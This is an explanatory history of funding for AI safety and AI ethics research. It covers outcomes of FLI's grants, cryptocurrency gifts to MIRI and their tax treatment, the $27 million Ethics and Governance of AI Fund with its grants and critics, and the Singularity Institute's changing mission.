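Many of the winners were already working on AI safety in 2015. Bostrom, Evans, Fallenstein, Grace, Christiano and Sotala all belonged to the small community around FHI and MIRI. Russell was newer to the subject, but he had co-written a public warning about superintelligent machines with Stephen Hawking and Tegmark in 2014. The grants mainly gave these people more time or more staff.

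The grants could make a bigger difference to academics who had never worked on safety, but some of them may only have relabeled their existing research. Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 to develop ways of calculating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy. He had published on such methods since 2013, and most of his papers in FLI's lists continue that work. More accurate calculation may well make AI systems safer, but he would probably have written many of these papers without the grant. In 2018 he won a second grant, of $100,000, to study how machines can learn people's values, which is much closer to the central problems of AI safety. He and Evans were the only 2015 winners who also led one of the ten projects in the second round.

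A better sign of lasting effects is what happened to the younger researchers:

- Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and continued to work on aligning machines with human goals.
- Jacob Steinhardt, a student of Liang's who received $88,050 for a summer program for gifted high-school students, became a professor at Berkeley and a leading safety researcher.
- Ramana Kumar, who received $36,750 to study how a machine could reason safely about changing its own code, later joined DeepMind's safety team.
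- Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, in 2021, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Most of the grant recipients were already interested in safety before the award. But a graduate student who wants to work on an unusual topic needs an adviser who can fund it and conferences that will accept the results, and the program helped with both. Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" at Berkeley in spring 2016. In June, Steinhardt and others ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's main conferences. One of the organizers reported to FLI that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions".

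Among the grantees, Russell had the most success in building an institution. In August 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, 16 times his FLI grant. Open Philanthropy had already singled out his approach as promising when it helped fund the 2015 round, so the competition may have made the later grant easier to justify.

The competition may also have influenced much larger funders. Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in a National Science Foundation call for proposals, which could reach many laboratories that would never have applied to FLI. But according to Open Philanthropy, the official in charge had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter from Puerto Rico, which FLI published before Musk announced his gift.

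## Cryptocurrency donations before 2021

Cryptocurrency owners usually gave by sending coins to MIRI, a simpler route than that of Musk's $10 million, which reached researchers through an application process, a review panel and a donor-advised fund. In 2017, cryptocurrency gifts made up about 42 percent of MIRI's contributions. Most came from a handful of people, and giving rose and fell with the price of the coins.

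### How a gift of coins works

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats cryptocurrency as property, not money. This rule dates from a 2014 IRS notice, according to National Law Review. Donated coins therefore follow much the same tax rules as donated shares.

People who sell cryptocurrency at a profit normally owe capital gains tax, but they owe none if they give the coins to a charity instead. Erb (2020), in *IRS Clarifies Tax Treatment for Virtual Currency Charitable Donations*, explains that they can also generally deduct the coins' full market value from their income. For coins held for a year or less, the deduction is limited to the lower of the purchase price and the market value, according to the IRS answer reprinted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Charities Given Guidance on Responsibilities When Receiving Donation of Virtual Currency*.

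Suppose a donor bought coins for $10,000 several years ago and they are now worth $100,000. The donor pays 20 percent tax on long-term gains and 37 percent on other income, the top federal rates since 2018, and has enough income to use the whole deduction.

| | Sell the coins and give the cash | Give the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | $18,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $82,000 | $100,000 |
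| Income tax saved | $30,340 | $37,000 |

If the donor gives the coins directly, the charity gets $18,000 more and the donor saves another $6,660 in tax. The government collects $24,660 less in tax. If the donor had bought the coins only six months before donating them, the charity would still get $100,000, but the deduction would be $10,000 and save the donor only $3,700.

Journal of Accountancy's *Qualified appraisal required for charitable contributions of cryptoassets* reports that in January 2023 the IRS's lawyers advised its staff to refuse deductions above $5,000 for donated cryptocurrency unless the donor had a qualified appraisal.

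The charity must then decide whether to sell. If it sells at once, it has $100,000, less any fees. If it waits, it has $200,000 if the price doubles, or $25,000 if the price falls by three quarters. The donor's deduction is $100,000 in every case. An editor's note on a Missouri Southern State University planned-giving page advises charities to sell on the next business day.

Selling donated coins is sensible for a small charity. If it would not spend $100,000 of its own cash on coins, it has little reason to keep $100,000 of donated ones. It also has salaries to pay, so a large loss would hurt it more than an equal gain would help. Donors who expect the price to rise can keep their coins and give later.

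### McCaleb's XRP

Jed McCaleb founded Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange, and created Ripple, a payment network with its own currency, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (January 2014) reported that he had given MIRI about $500,000 in XRP, the largest single gift MIRI had received. MIRI counted the gift as income for 2013, so the coins probably arrived before the end of that year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) puts the gift at 33 percent of 2013 contributions.

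MIRI (2014) expected the gift and its winter fundraiser to pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team. The gift left MIRI with more XRP than it wanted to keep, so it invited supporters to buy some. Selling so much of a little-traded currency on an exchange might have pushed down the price.

MIRI wanted to reduce its holdings, but it also said it hoped to increase the number of Ripple users. That second aim helped McCaleb's project more than AI safety. MIRI's post quoted a favourable account of Ripple, and some readers could have taken it as investment advice from an organization they trusted.

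XRP traded at roughly two cents at the time, so McCaleb's gift was about 25 million XRP. By that summer the price had fallen below half a cent, and the whole gift would have been worth less than $125,000. CoinDesk later listed XRP at $2.29. At that price the coins would have been worth about $57 million, more than three times everything Open Philanthropy has given MIRI. MIRI was still right to want to sell, because it had spent only about $700,000 in 2013 and could not have known which of 2014's cryptocurrencies would last.

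McCaleb launched another currency, Stellar, in the summer of 2014. Each new user got 6,000 free stellars and could send 1,000 more to someone else at no cost. *MIRI 2014 Summer Matching Challenge and one-off opportunity to donate for free* (2014), a post on LessWrong, urged readers to sign up and send their stellars to MIRI. More than 3,000 accounts did, and by mid-August they had given over 850,000 stellars, according to MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014), probably worth no more than a few thousand dollars. MIRI did not count them towards its fundraiser because their value was unstable.

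### The 2017 boom

Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2017, and MIRI raised $5.85 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. In May an anonymous donor gave it $1.01 million in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In December, near the end of MIRI's annual fundraiser, Buterin gave $763,970 in Ether. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) gives the fundraiser's total as $2,504,625, so Buterin supplied about 31 percent of it.

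Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) names two Bitcoin investors, Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden, among MIRI's other large donors. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, also donated Bitcoin to MIRI by matching other people's gifts.

| Date | Donor | Currency | Value when given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2014 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | About $500,000 |
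| May 2017 | Anonymous | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Smith and the Crowleys | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | Bitcoin | $59,251 |

Cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of the money raised in MIRI's December fundraiser, or about $1.65 million. Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the three poker players gave 90 percent of that. MIRI's highest target was $1.25 million, and without these six donors it would have raised about $1 million.

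US tax law probably mattered less to the largest gifts than the worked example suggests. The anonymous donor of May 2017 lived outside the United States. Buterin grew up in Canada and probably did not owe US tax either. The tax rules may have encouraged American donors, but the simpler explanation for the largest gifts is that the donors had suddenly become much richer.

MIRI used the money to grow. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than it had planned. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists about $300,000 for securing and renovating a larger office and $170,000 for nine research interns. MIRI also ran workshops to recruit programmers and raised the pay of some staff who earned well below market rates. It hired three researchers in the year after the fundraiser, towards a goal of ten by the end of 2019.

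The renovation was a sensible use of a windfall because it was a one-time expense. Higher salaries and more staff would cost MIRI money every year, whatever happened to the price of Ether.

### Three fundraisers compared

MIRI's fundraiser brought in much less the next year, and less again the year after that.

| Year | Raised | Donors | From cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | 66% |
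| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | About 6% |
| 2019 | $601,120 | 259 | — |

MIRI had about as many donors in 2018 as in 2017, and almost all of the fall in donations was in cryptocurrency, which dropped from about $1.65 million to about $57,000. Other gifts rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000. But MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) shows that the 2018 total included $229,000 in matching money from another poker players' drive, apparently not in cryptocurrency, while the 2017 match had been in Bitcoin. Excluding the match in both years, other gifts fell by about a fifth.

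MIRI's fundraiser totals overstate the drop in donations in 2018. It raised $5.1 million over the whole year, only 12 percent less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency donations fell by $1.2 million but still made up 23 percent of the total. Most of them may have come from a Canadian donor whom MIRI calls "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who gave $1.02 million.

MIRI had hoped to raise $1 million in the 2019 fundraiser. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, its head of growth, Colm Ó Riain, offered eight possible reasons for missing the goal and said that MIRI did not know how much each one mattered:

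- Ether was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for a better price.
- MIRI had stopped publishing much of its research. Some donors disagreed with this, and others felt they could no longer judge the work.
- A 2018 change in US tax law had led some supporters to alter the size or timing of their gifts.
- MIRI took part in one outside matching scheme, down from three.
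- MIRI had grown, so some donors may have thought that another dollar would do less good there.
- A few large donors had a big effect on each year's total, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.
- Some supporters who had been earning money to give away had left to work on the problems directly.
- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have moved some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018.

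Low cryptocurrency prices explain most of the fall in donations to MIRI from 2017 to 2018 but little of the fall from 2018 to 2019. Only about $57,000 came from cryptocurrency in 2018, and the 2019 total was $350,000 lower than the 2018 total. About two thirds of that drop came from losing the poker players' matching funds. MIRI also lost any donations that supporters had made only because they would be matched.

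Prices still affected the 2019 result in another way, because a recovery would probably have brought back some of the large donors. Prices later recovered, and MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts together worth about $20 million.

MIRI started 2020 with enough cash to last 1.2 to 1.4 years, so it could continue most of its plans. Open Philanthropy then made MIRI's income much steadier. Its new two-year grant and the rest of an earlier one provided $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget.

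### Ben Delo's share of the 2020 grant

In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced the new $7,703,750 grant and credited $1.46 million of it to Ben Delo, a British co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Delo did not end up paying any of the $1.46 million.

In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) announced that Delo would initially give about $5 million a year, which Open Philanthropy would spend on protecting humanity's long-term future. Delo had come to the subject through Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advises rich donors, rather than through Yudkowsky's writing. He argued that people alive now might be able to safeguard a vast number of descendants.

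Later in 2020, US prosecutors accused BitMEX's founders of failing to set up controls against money laundering. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. Karnofsky updated the post to say that Open Philanthropy had never received money from Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants it had planned to share with him. Open Philanthropy's public record of the MIRI grant gives the amount as $6,243,750, which excludes Delo's planned share.

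Delo pleaded guilty two years after being charged and paid a $10 million fine, and President Trump later pardoned him, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *The British crypto billionaire funding free speech battles against the police*. The Financial Times' *Pardoned crypto tycoon gives £20mn to UK maths and physics institute* (2026) reports that he has since pledged up to £20 million to the institute.

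MIRI still got the full grant because Delo's promise went through Open Philanthropy, a much richer donor, which covered the loss. If Delo had promised the $1.46 million directly to MIRI, MIRI might have had to find the money elsewhere or cut its plans.

### Other recipients and donors

Much less is public about cryptocurrency gifts to other AI safety organizations before 2021. According to MIRI's accounts, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports researchers in the field, gave MIRI $200,000 in 2017 and $300,000 in 2020, the latter half of what MIRI had expected that year. MIRI does not say in its posts whether any of this money began as cryptocurrency.

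The poker players supported ten charities in 2017, and most of the $4.5 million their drive raised went to causes other than AI. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, received $588,000.

MIRI also received $132,226 from Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed in 2022. MIRI lists the firm among donors who have given little or nothing in the past five years, so almost all of the money must have arrived before May 2021.

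### Why these donors gave to AI safety

Most people who got rich from cryptocurrency gave nothing to AI safety, but those who did often used the same websites as MIRI's supporters. Timelines reports that several of MIRI's larger donors first came across MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010. The Stellar appeal on LessWrong also shows that news of a new currency and of MIRI's fundraisers reached the same readers.

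In November 2018, the cryptocurrency company WeTrust ran a matching drive that gives a rough idea of how many owners of Ether supported MIRI. Buterin had designed the matching method with the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig to favour charities with many donors. It takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots and squares the result. If 64 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 64, and the charity should receive $4,096. If one person gives $64, the root is 8, and the charity receives only the $64. The organizer scales the amounts down if the matching fund is too small.

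MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts, and the Lupus Foundation came second with 22. MIRI won over 91 percent of the matching fund, but because Ether was so cheap, the whole campaign brought it only a little more than $31,000. The result does not prove that Ether owners in general preferred AI safety, because MIRI's supporters had studied the rules and had a strong reason to take part.

Early buyers of Bitcoin or Ether may also have been unusually open to speculative warnings about AI from a small group of outsiders, because they had profited from a technology that most economists and bankers dismissed. This is plausible but hard to test, and success with Bitcoin is no evidence that the warnings are correct.

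Sudden wealth explains the timing of these donations better than the choice of cause. Shared forums seem the best explanation for that choice, because donors encountered MIRI's arguments there before they had much money to give. The forums also helped supporters reach richer people. A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, described how members of investment groups linked to LessWrong and effective altruism had tried to contact Buterin. He donated less than two days after their discussions began, though the commenter was unsure how much difference they had made.

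### McCaleb and the Astera Institute

McCaleb was interested in AI before he made his fortune. "Crypto was, in some sense, a big detour," he told Forbes in March 2026, adding that he had wanted to work on AI the whole time. The profile, *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (QOSHE, 2026), estimates his wealth at $3.9 billion. In 2020, he and his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou, founded the Astera Institute, a California nonprofit.

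Astera now funds the development of AGI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion across ten years to designing AI that works more like the brain, about 1,300 times the total he has donated to MIRI. George, who leads the work, co-founded Vicarious, in which Musk had invested to monitor AI development. Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million over a decade for research on how the brain produces thought and experience.

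McCaleb and Chou (2026), in *Sharpening Astera's focus*, argue that governments and companies neglect research that is risky, slow or unpopular. Thiel gave almost the same reason for supporting the Singularity Institute in 2007. Companies now spend enormous sums on AI, but McCaleb says they put nearly all of it into transformers, the design behind today's language models, and neglect other approaches. He says nobody yet knows how to keep the goals of transformer-based systems in line with human values as circumstances change. He thinks people would have a better chance of understanding a machine that worked more like a human brain.

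The weakness in this argument is that scientists do not understand the brain well either, which is why Astera is spending $600 million to study it. People also lie and seek power, so a machine modelled on them would not automatically be safe. The argument would be stronger if neuroscientists first learned how the brain forms its goals and engineers then used that knowledge, but Astera is running both programs at once.

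Astera plans to publish its research openly, which lets outside scientists check it but would let less careful developers copy a successful design. Astera promises in *AI Safety* to weigh possible harms before releasing code or results. Its largest safety project is Simplex, a group that studies how brains and artificial networks organize information and hopes to build tools for examining the most advanced AI systems.

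## The 2017 Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

On January 10, 2017, a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million fund for research on how AI was already affecting people's lives. The donors were worried about software that helped decide who got a loan, who waited for trial in jail and which news stories people saw. The fund had little to do with existential risk. It was nearly three times the size of Musk's pledge to FLI, and one of its two largest donors, Reid Hoffman, had backed OpenAI with Musk thirteen months earlier.

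### Donors and management

Hoffman and Omidyar Network each committed $10 million, according to the launch announcement (Omidyar Network, 2017). Omidyar Network is an investment firm through which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam also make grants. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta committed $1 million each.

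The donors expected others to join them, but Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund as it was closing, found that it had raised only $26 million. They do not list Pallotta among the donors, so the fund may never have received his $1 million.

The Miami Foundation, a local charity that also manages money for other organizations, held the fund and handled its payments. Most of the money went to the MIT Media Lab, which develops new technology and studies its uses, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, mainly from a legal and policy perspective. The donors called the two centers "anchor institutions".

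These two centers also helped decide where the money went. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists eight principals of the fund, four of whom worked at the Media Lab or Berkman Klein, including Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Berkman Klein. FLI's competition had also funded people close to its organizers, but only after outside reviewers had compared the proposals.

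### What the donors wanted to fix

Ito was most concerned about bias. A program that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices in them. If police have arrested more people in one neighborhood, for instance, a program trained on arrest records may rate everyone who lives there as more dangerous.

Hoffman stressed accountability. He said that AI could influence decisions about education, health care and criminal justice while the data and code behind them were "largely invisible". Someone refused a loan by a bank officer can ask why, but if a program makes the decision, even the bank's staff may not know the reason.

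Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a future machine that would be extremely good at achieving the wrong goal. The fund's donors worried about systems that often worked poorly and caused harm because people relied on them too much or used them unfairly. These problems called for different experts from the mathematicians MIRI had hired, so the new fund wanted lawyers, social scientists, journalists and even faith leaders to work with engineers.

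The two fields overlapped a little. The fund gave $250,000 to the AI governance program that began at FHI, and $252,291 to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, whose director, Huw Price, had co-founded CSER. The two grants made up about 2 percent of the fund's awards.

Hoffman's support for OpenAI was compatible with his support for the fund. OpenAI's founders wanted to develop powerful AI for everyone's benefit, but that would do nothing about the programs that courts, banks and social networks were already using. Johnson (2017), in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*, treated both gifts as reflecting the same concern about AI's effects. Hoffman also had a business interest in the subject, as Microsoft had just bought LinkedIn and he joined Microsoft's board in March 2017.

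### The first $7.6 million

The fund announced its first grants in July 2017. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the two anchor institutions received $5.9 million, or 78 percent, for work on news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving vehicles. Seven other organizations shared $1.7 million. The table shows their plans and the total each had received by the time the fund closed.

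| Organization | Planned work | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Bias and data collection in health care and other services | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Brazil | AI in Latin America, and a conference on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | How to make AI decisions understandable | $252,291 |
| Access Now, Brussels | Guidance on the EU's new data protection law | $200,000 |
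| Data & Society, New York | The hidden human labor in "intelligent" systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | A research conference on fairness and accountability | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

The totals add up to $1.86 million, only slightly more than the seven received in July 2017, so most of them probably got little or nothing in later rounds.

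The fund chose its grantees without an open competition. John Bracken of the Knight Foundation told TechCrunch that the donors had looked for projects that would connect different fields and complement the two anchor institutions (the Media Lab reposted the article as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*). Each grantee had to produce something within twelve months. Musk's grantees had up to three years, which suited basic research better.

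### Later grants

In October 2017 the fund set up a steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote. The committee hired Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy work on AI, as director. Etulain and colleagues write that the fund wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", meaning quick decisions without a very formal process. It made grants in three ways:

| Type of grant | Awards | Total | Share |
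|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Grants found through personal networks | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| Open competition on AI and the news | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |
| All awards | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% |

Berkman Klein received $8.3 million and the Media Lab $6.2 million. Hwang and the anchors found most of the other recipients among people and organizations they already knew. The largest of the other grants was $750,000 to The Markup, a new publication that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Harvard's Shorenstein Center got $700,000 for work on media manipulation.

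Only the news competition was open to everyone. More than 500 applicants entered, half of them from outside the United States, according to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Seven won, or about 1.4 percent, compared with 12 percent in FLI's first round. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2019) describes their projects as ways to fight misinformation on messaging apps, search large numbers of documents and detect AI-generated fakes. One winner, Tattle, archives misinformation circulating in India. Its founders used their $100,000 to quit their jobs and turn a volunteer project into an organization.

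Choosing grantees through contacts saved time and spared hundreds of people from writing hopeless applications. It also concentrated the money in universities, which received 80 percent of it, and in the United States, where all but six of the 39 grantees were based. The response to the news competition suggests that the fund could have found many more candidates abroad if it had looked for them earlier.

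### What the fund paid for

Grantees produced more than 250 publications and about 20 software tools. The evaluators checked citations for 45 of the academic papers and found that a third had at least 100 and almost a third had five or fewer. About one grantee in four linked its work to a specific change in public policy or company practice. Seven grantees, which received $1.4 million in total, reported nothing beyond their papers or prototypes.

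These results come mostly from the grantees' own reports and interviews. The Miami Foundation commissioned the evaluation, and only eight of the 37 grantees surveyed responded. The fund set no measures of success at the start, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its aims four years later.

The clearest legal victories were in Massachusetts. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 to campaign against government use of face recognition. It hired a lawyer with technical knowledge, filed public records requests, testified before the legislature and organized a week of action with students. The evaluators credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans. In October 2021 Boston's city council voted unanimously to put police surveillance technology under its oversight. San Francisco and two other California cities had already banned face recognition,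 so some Massachusetts towns might have acted anyway. But eight bans in one state are a lot for $500,000, and the ACLU said the new lawyer had made the campaign possible.

At the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell studied how to test software for illegal discrimination. European courts decide such cases one at a time, and judges choose which people to compare and how large a difference matters. The researchers concluded that a program could not make these choices but could give a court useful figures. They proposed comparing a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, separately for each kind of applicant.

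Suppose that 200 people apply to a company for two kinds of job.

| Job | Men hired | Women hired | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Designer | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 58 | 82 |

Within each job, women and men were hired at the same rate. Women are 20 percent of both the hired and the rejected engineers, and 80 percent of both groups of designers. The overall result looks like discrimination, with women making up 30 percent of those hired but 59 percent of those rejected, because most women applied for the job with fewer openings. A court might still ask why they did, which these figures don't explain.

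Amazon added the test to a tool for its cloud computing customers, and the bank HSBC also drew on the research. The paper therefore reached much further than most academic work on fairness, although companies can choose whether to run the test and what to do about the result.

The two anchor institutions jointly studied software that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. In a 2018 paper, Chelsea Barabas of the Media Lab, Ito, Zittrain and two colleagues argued that researchers should use the data to find out why people get into trouble and what would help them, rather than to make the predictions more accurate or less biased. Members of both centers also wrote to the Massachusetts legislature, asking it to investigate such software more thoroughly, and legislators changed a bill in line with their advice.

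FAT ML was a workshop attached to larger machine-learning conferences until one of the fund's smaller grants, $166,714, helped it become a separate conference. Now called FAccT, it is still one of the main places to publish research on fair and accountable AI.

### Ochigame's criticism

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months as a graduate student in Ito's AI ethics group, attacked the whole field in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. A company that sells face recognition to the police would rather publish ethical principles, or accept a law that requires tests for bias, than face a ban. Research on making such systems fairer suits that preference because it assumes that someone will use them.

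The main evidence concerned the Partnership on AI, a group that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of prediction software before trial. The Media Lab's researchers opposed such software altogether, but the draft set out requirements for using it responsibly. One researcher complained that this treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve.

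Ochigame and three colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed in a private message to a hedge fund manager that its staff "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

Ochigame had more trouble showing that companies controlled the fund, and acknowledged that they had not paid into it. Ochigame complained that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals should have made the Media Lab bold enough to break with industry, but had not. The fund had personal ties to industry through Hwang, who had come from Google, and Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the FAT conference alongside the fund.

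The fund's grants only partly support Ochigame's argument. Amazon's use of the Oxford test is the kind of technical adjustment that Ochigame described. But the fund also paid for the ACLU's campaign to ban face recognition, which Microsoft and Amazon were selling, and for the Media Lab research that Ochigame cited against the Partnership. Hoffman and Omidyar evidently did not stop grantees from attacking the industry that had made them rich, though advocacy groups received only about 5 percent of the fund's money.

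*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, examined financial ties more systematically, using position papers on AI's social effects in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. In ten of the 17 papers, at least one author had at some time received money from a large technology company. The count includes past awards and consulting work, and it does not measure whether these ties changed anyone's conclusions.

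### Replies to Ochigame

Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and neither center seems to have published a detailed answer. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), by the technology scholar Ben Green, describes a "heated debate" after the article. Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, who study technology's effects on workers and on racial inequality, pointed out that many researchers in the area had never called their work "ethical AI". Their objection is a good one, because Ochigame's account gives companies credit for a subject others had been studying for years.

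Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar affiliated with Berkman Klein, addressed a related question in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), a few weeks before the article appeared. She agreed that companies used the word "ethics" to fend off regulation. But she thought some critics went too far and dismissed moral reasoning itself, which people need in order to say what is wrong with a technology.

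Zittrain described the fund very differently to the evaluators in October 2021, though he was not responding to Ochigame. He worried that companies would set the direction of AI research because they had the most data and employed the most researchers with doctorates. The fund's leaders had meant it to counter that influence. On that view, its main weakness was its size, since $23 million over five years was tiny compared with the companies' research budgets.

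The essay has continued to find readers. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, reprinted it in full.

### The Epstein scandal and the end of the fund

Ochigame had left the Media Lab on August 15, 2019, the day Ito apologized for his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking of girls. Ito had accepted money from Epstein for the Media Lab and for his own investment funds after Epstein pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. Ito resigned from MIT that September and gave up his seat on the Knight Foundation's board. Epstein did not donate to the AI fund, but the fund lost Ito, who was one of its founders and its best-known spokesman.

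The Media Lab may also have lost a grant because of the scandal. Berkman Klein received annual grants for 2017, 2018 and 2019, while the Media Lab's stopped after 2018. Berkman Klein's second year ended around September 2019, so the donors were probably deciding on the third year just as Ito left. The donors may have planned to fund the Media Lab for only two years, but renewing its funding that autumn would have been awkward.

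The fund made nearly all its grants by the end of 2019, and its last project finished in 2022. It closed because it had spent its money and no one had replaced the original donors. About $2.7 million of the $26 million did not go to grantees, and some of that must have paid for staff, administration and the evaluation.

Berkman Klein and the Media Lab did not continue their partnership, and they no longer seem to offer the university courses they developed with the fund's support. Berkman Klein was still publishing work on AI ethics in November 2026. Some grantees did better. The Markup had raised $25 million by the time its grant ended in 2019, and DigiChina, which translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, moved to Stanford with several years of funding from the Ford Foundation.

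### Hoffman and Omidyar Network after the fund

Hoffman has become one of the best-known optimists about AI. In *Superagency*, his January 2025 book with Greg Beato, he argued that AI would give individuals more power over their own lives. He thinks developers should release systems to the public early, learn from what goes wrong and improve them, and he is wary of strict rules made in advance. This view contrasts with the bans on face recognition that his money had helped to win. He and the cancer doctor Siddhartha Mukherjee also launched Manas AI, which uses AI to look for new drugs, in January 2025.

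Omidyar Network has stayed closer to the 2017 fund's concerns. In October 2025 it joined nine other grantmakers, including the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations, in a program called Humanity AI. Hoffman is not among the partners. They pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, jobs, culture and security, and planned to make grants from a shared pool in 2026. The pledge is about 20 times what the 2017 fund paid out.

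## How donors affected research agendas and public image

A donor can shape an organization by choosing to fund it over others, by setting or hinting at conditions, and by lending it their reputation. In AI safety before 2017, the choice of whom to fund mattered most, because early donors helped determine which organizations survived. There is little sign that they told researchers what to study, and their fame affected press coverage far more than the research.

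### The Singularity Institute's stated mission

Timelines has collected the mission statements from the Singularity Institute's tax returns. The table gives the first version in full and shortens the others.

| Tax years | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable AGI that can modify itself, and build a research community for AGI and safe AI |
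| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, build a research community, and otherwise help humanity survive new technology |
| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, still opens with the 2013 mission wording. The Institute had gone from planning to build a machine intelligence to wanting a good outcome whoever built it. It kept the original plan as a fallback, since the last item in the 2013 mission was to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

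A staff appointment explains the first change in the mission better than Thiel's influence does. In 2007 the Institute made Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, its director of research, and the next year it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. This would explain why the 2007 mission mentioned a community for AGI research. Thiel had joined the Board of Advisors the year before the change, so he could have influenced it, but he wanted faster progress in AI, and the new wording added safety. The Institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Thiel gave about $250,000 that year, so if he minded, it did not stop him from giving.

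Thiel's advisory post probably gave him little influence. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser recalled phoning the Institute's advisers when he became director in late 2011. Most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. The staff seem to have followed their own interests. They told GiveWell that earlier that year the president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of experts to sort out research on subjects such as diet and nutrition, which donors worried about AI are unlikely to have requested.

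### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The Institute's biggest change of direction came before Thiel had donated anything. In April 2001, Yudkowsky described the Institute's long-term purpose as building a "seed AI", a self-improving program that would become the first AI to surpass people. He already wanted this AI to be benevolent, but in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he later criticized himself for spending 2001 finding new justifications for the same plan instead of admitting that it was wrong.

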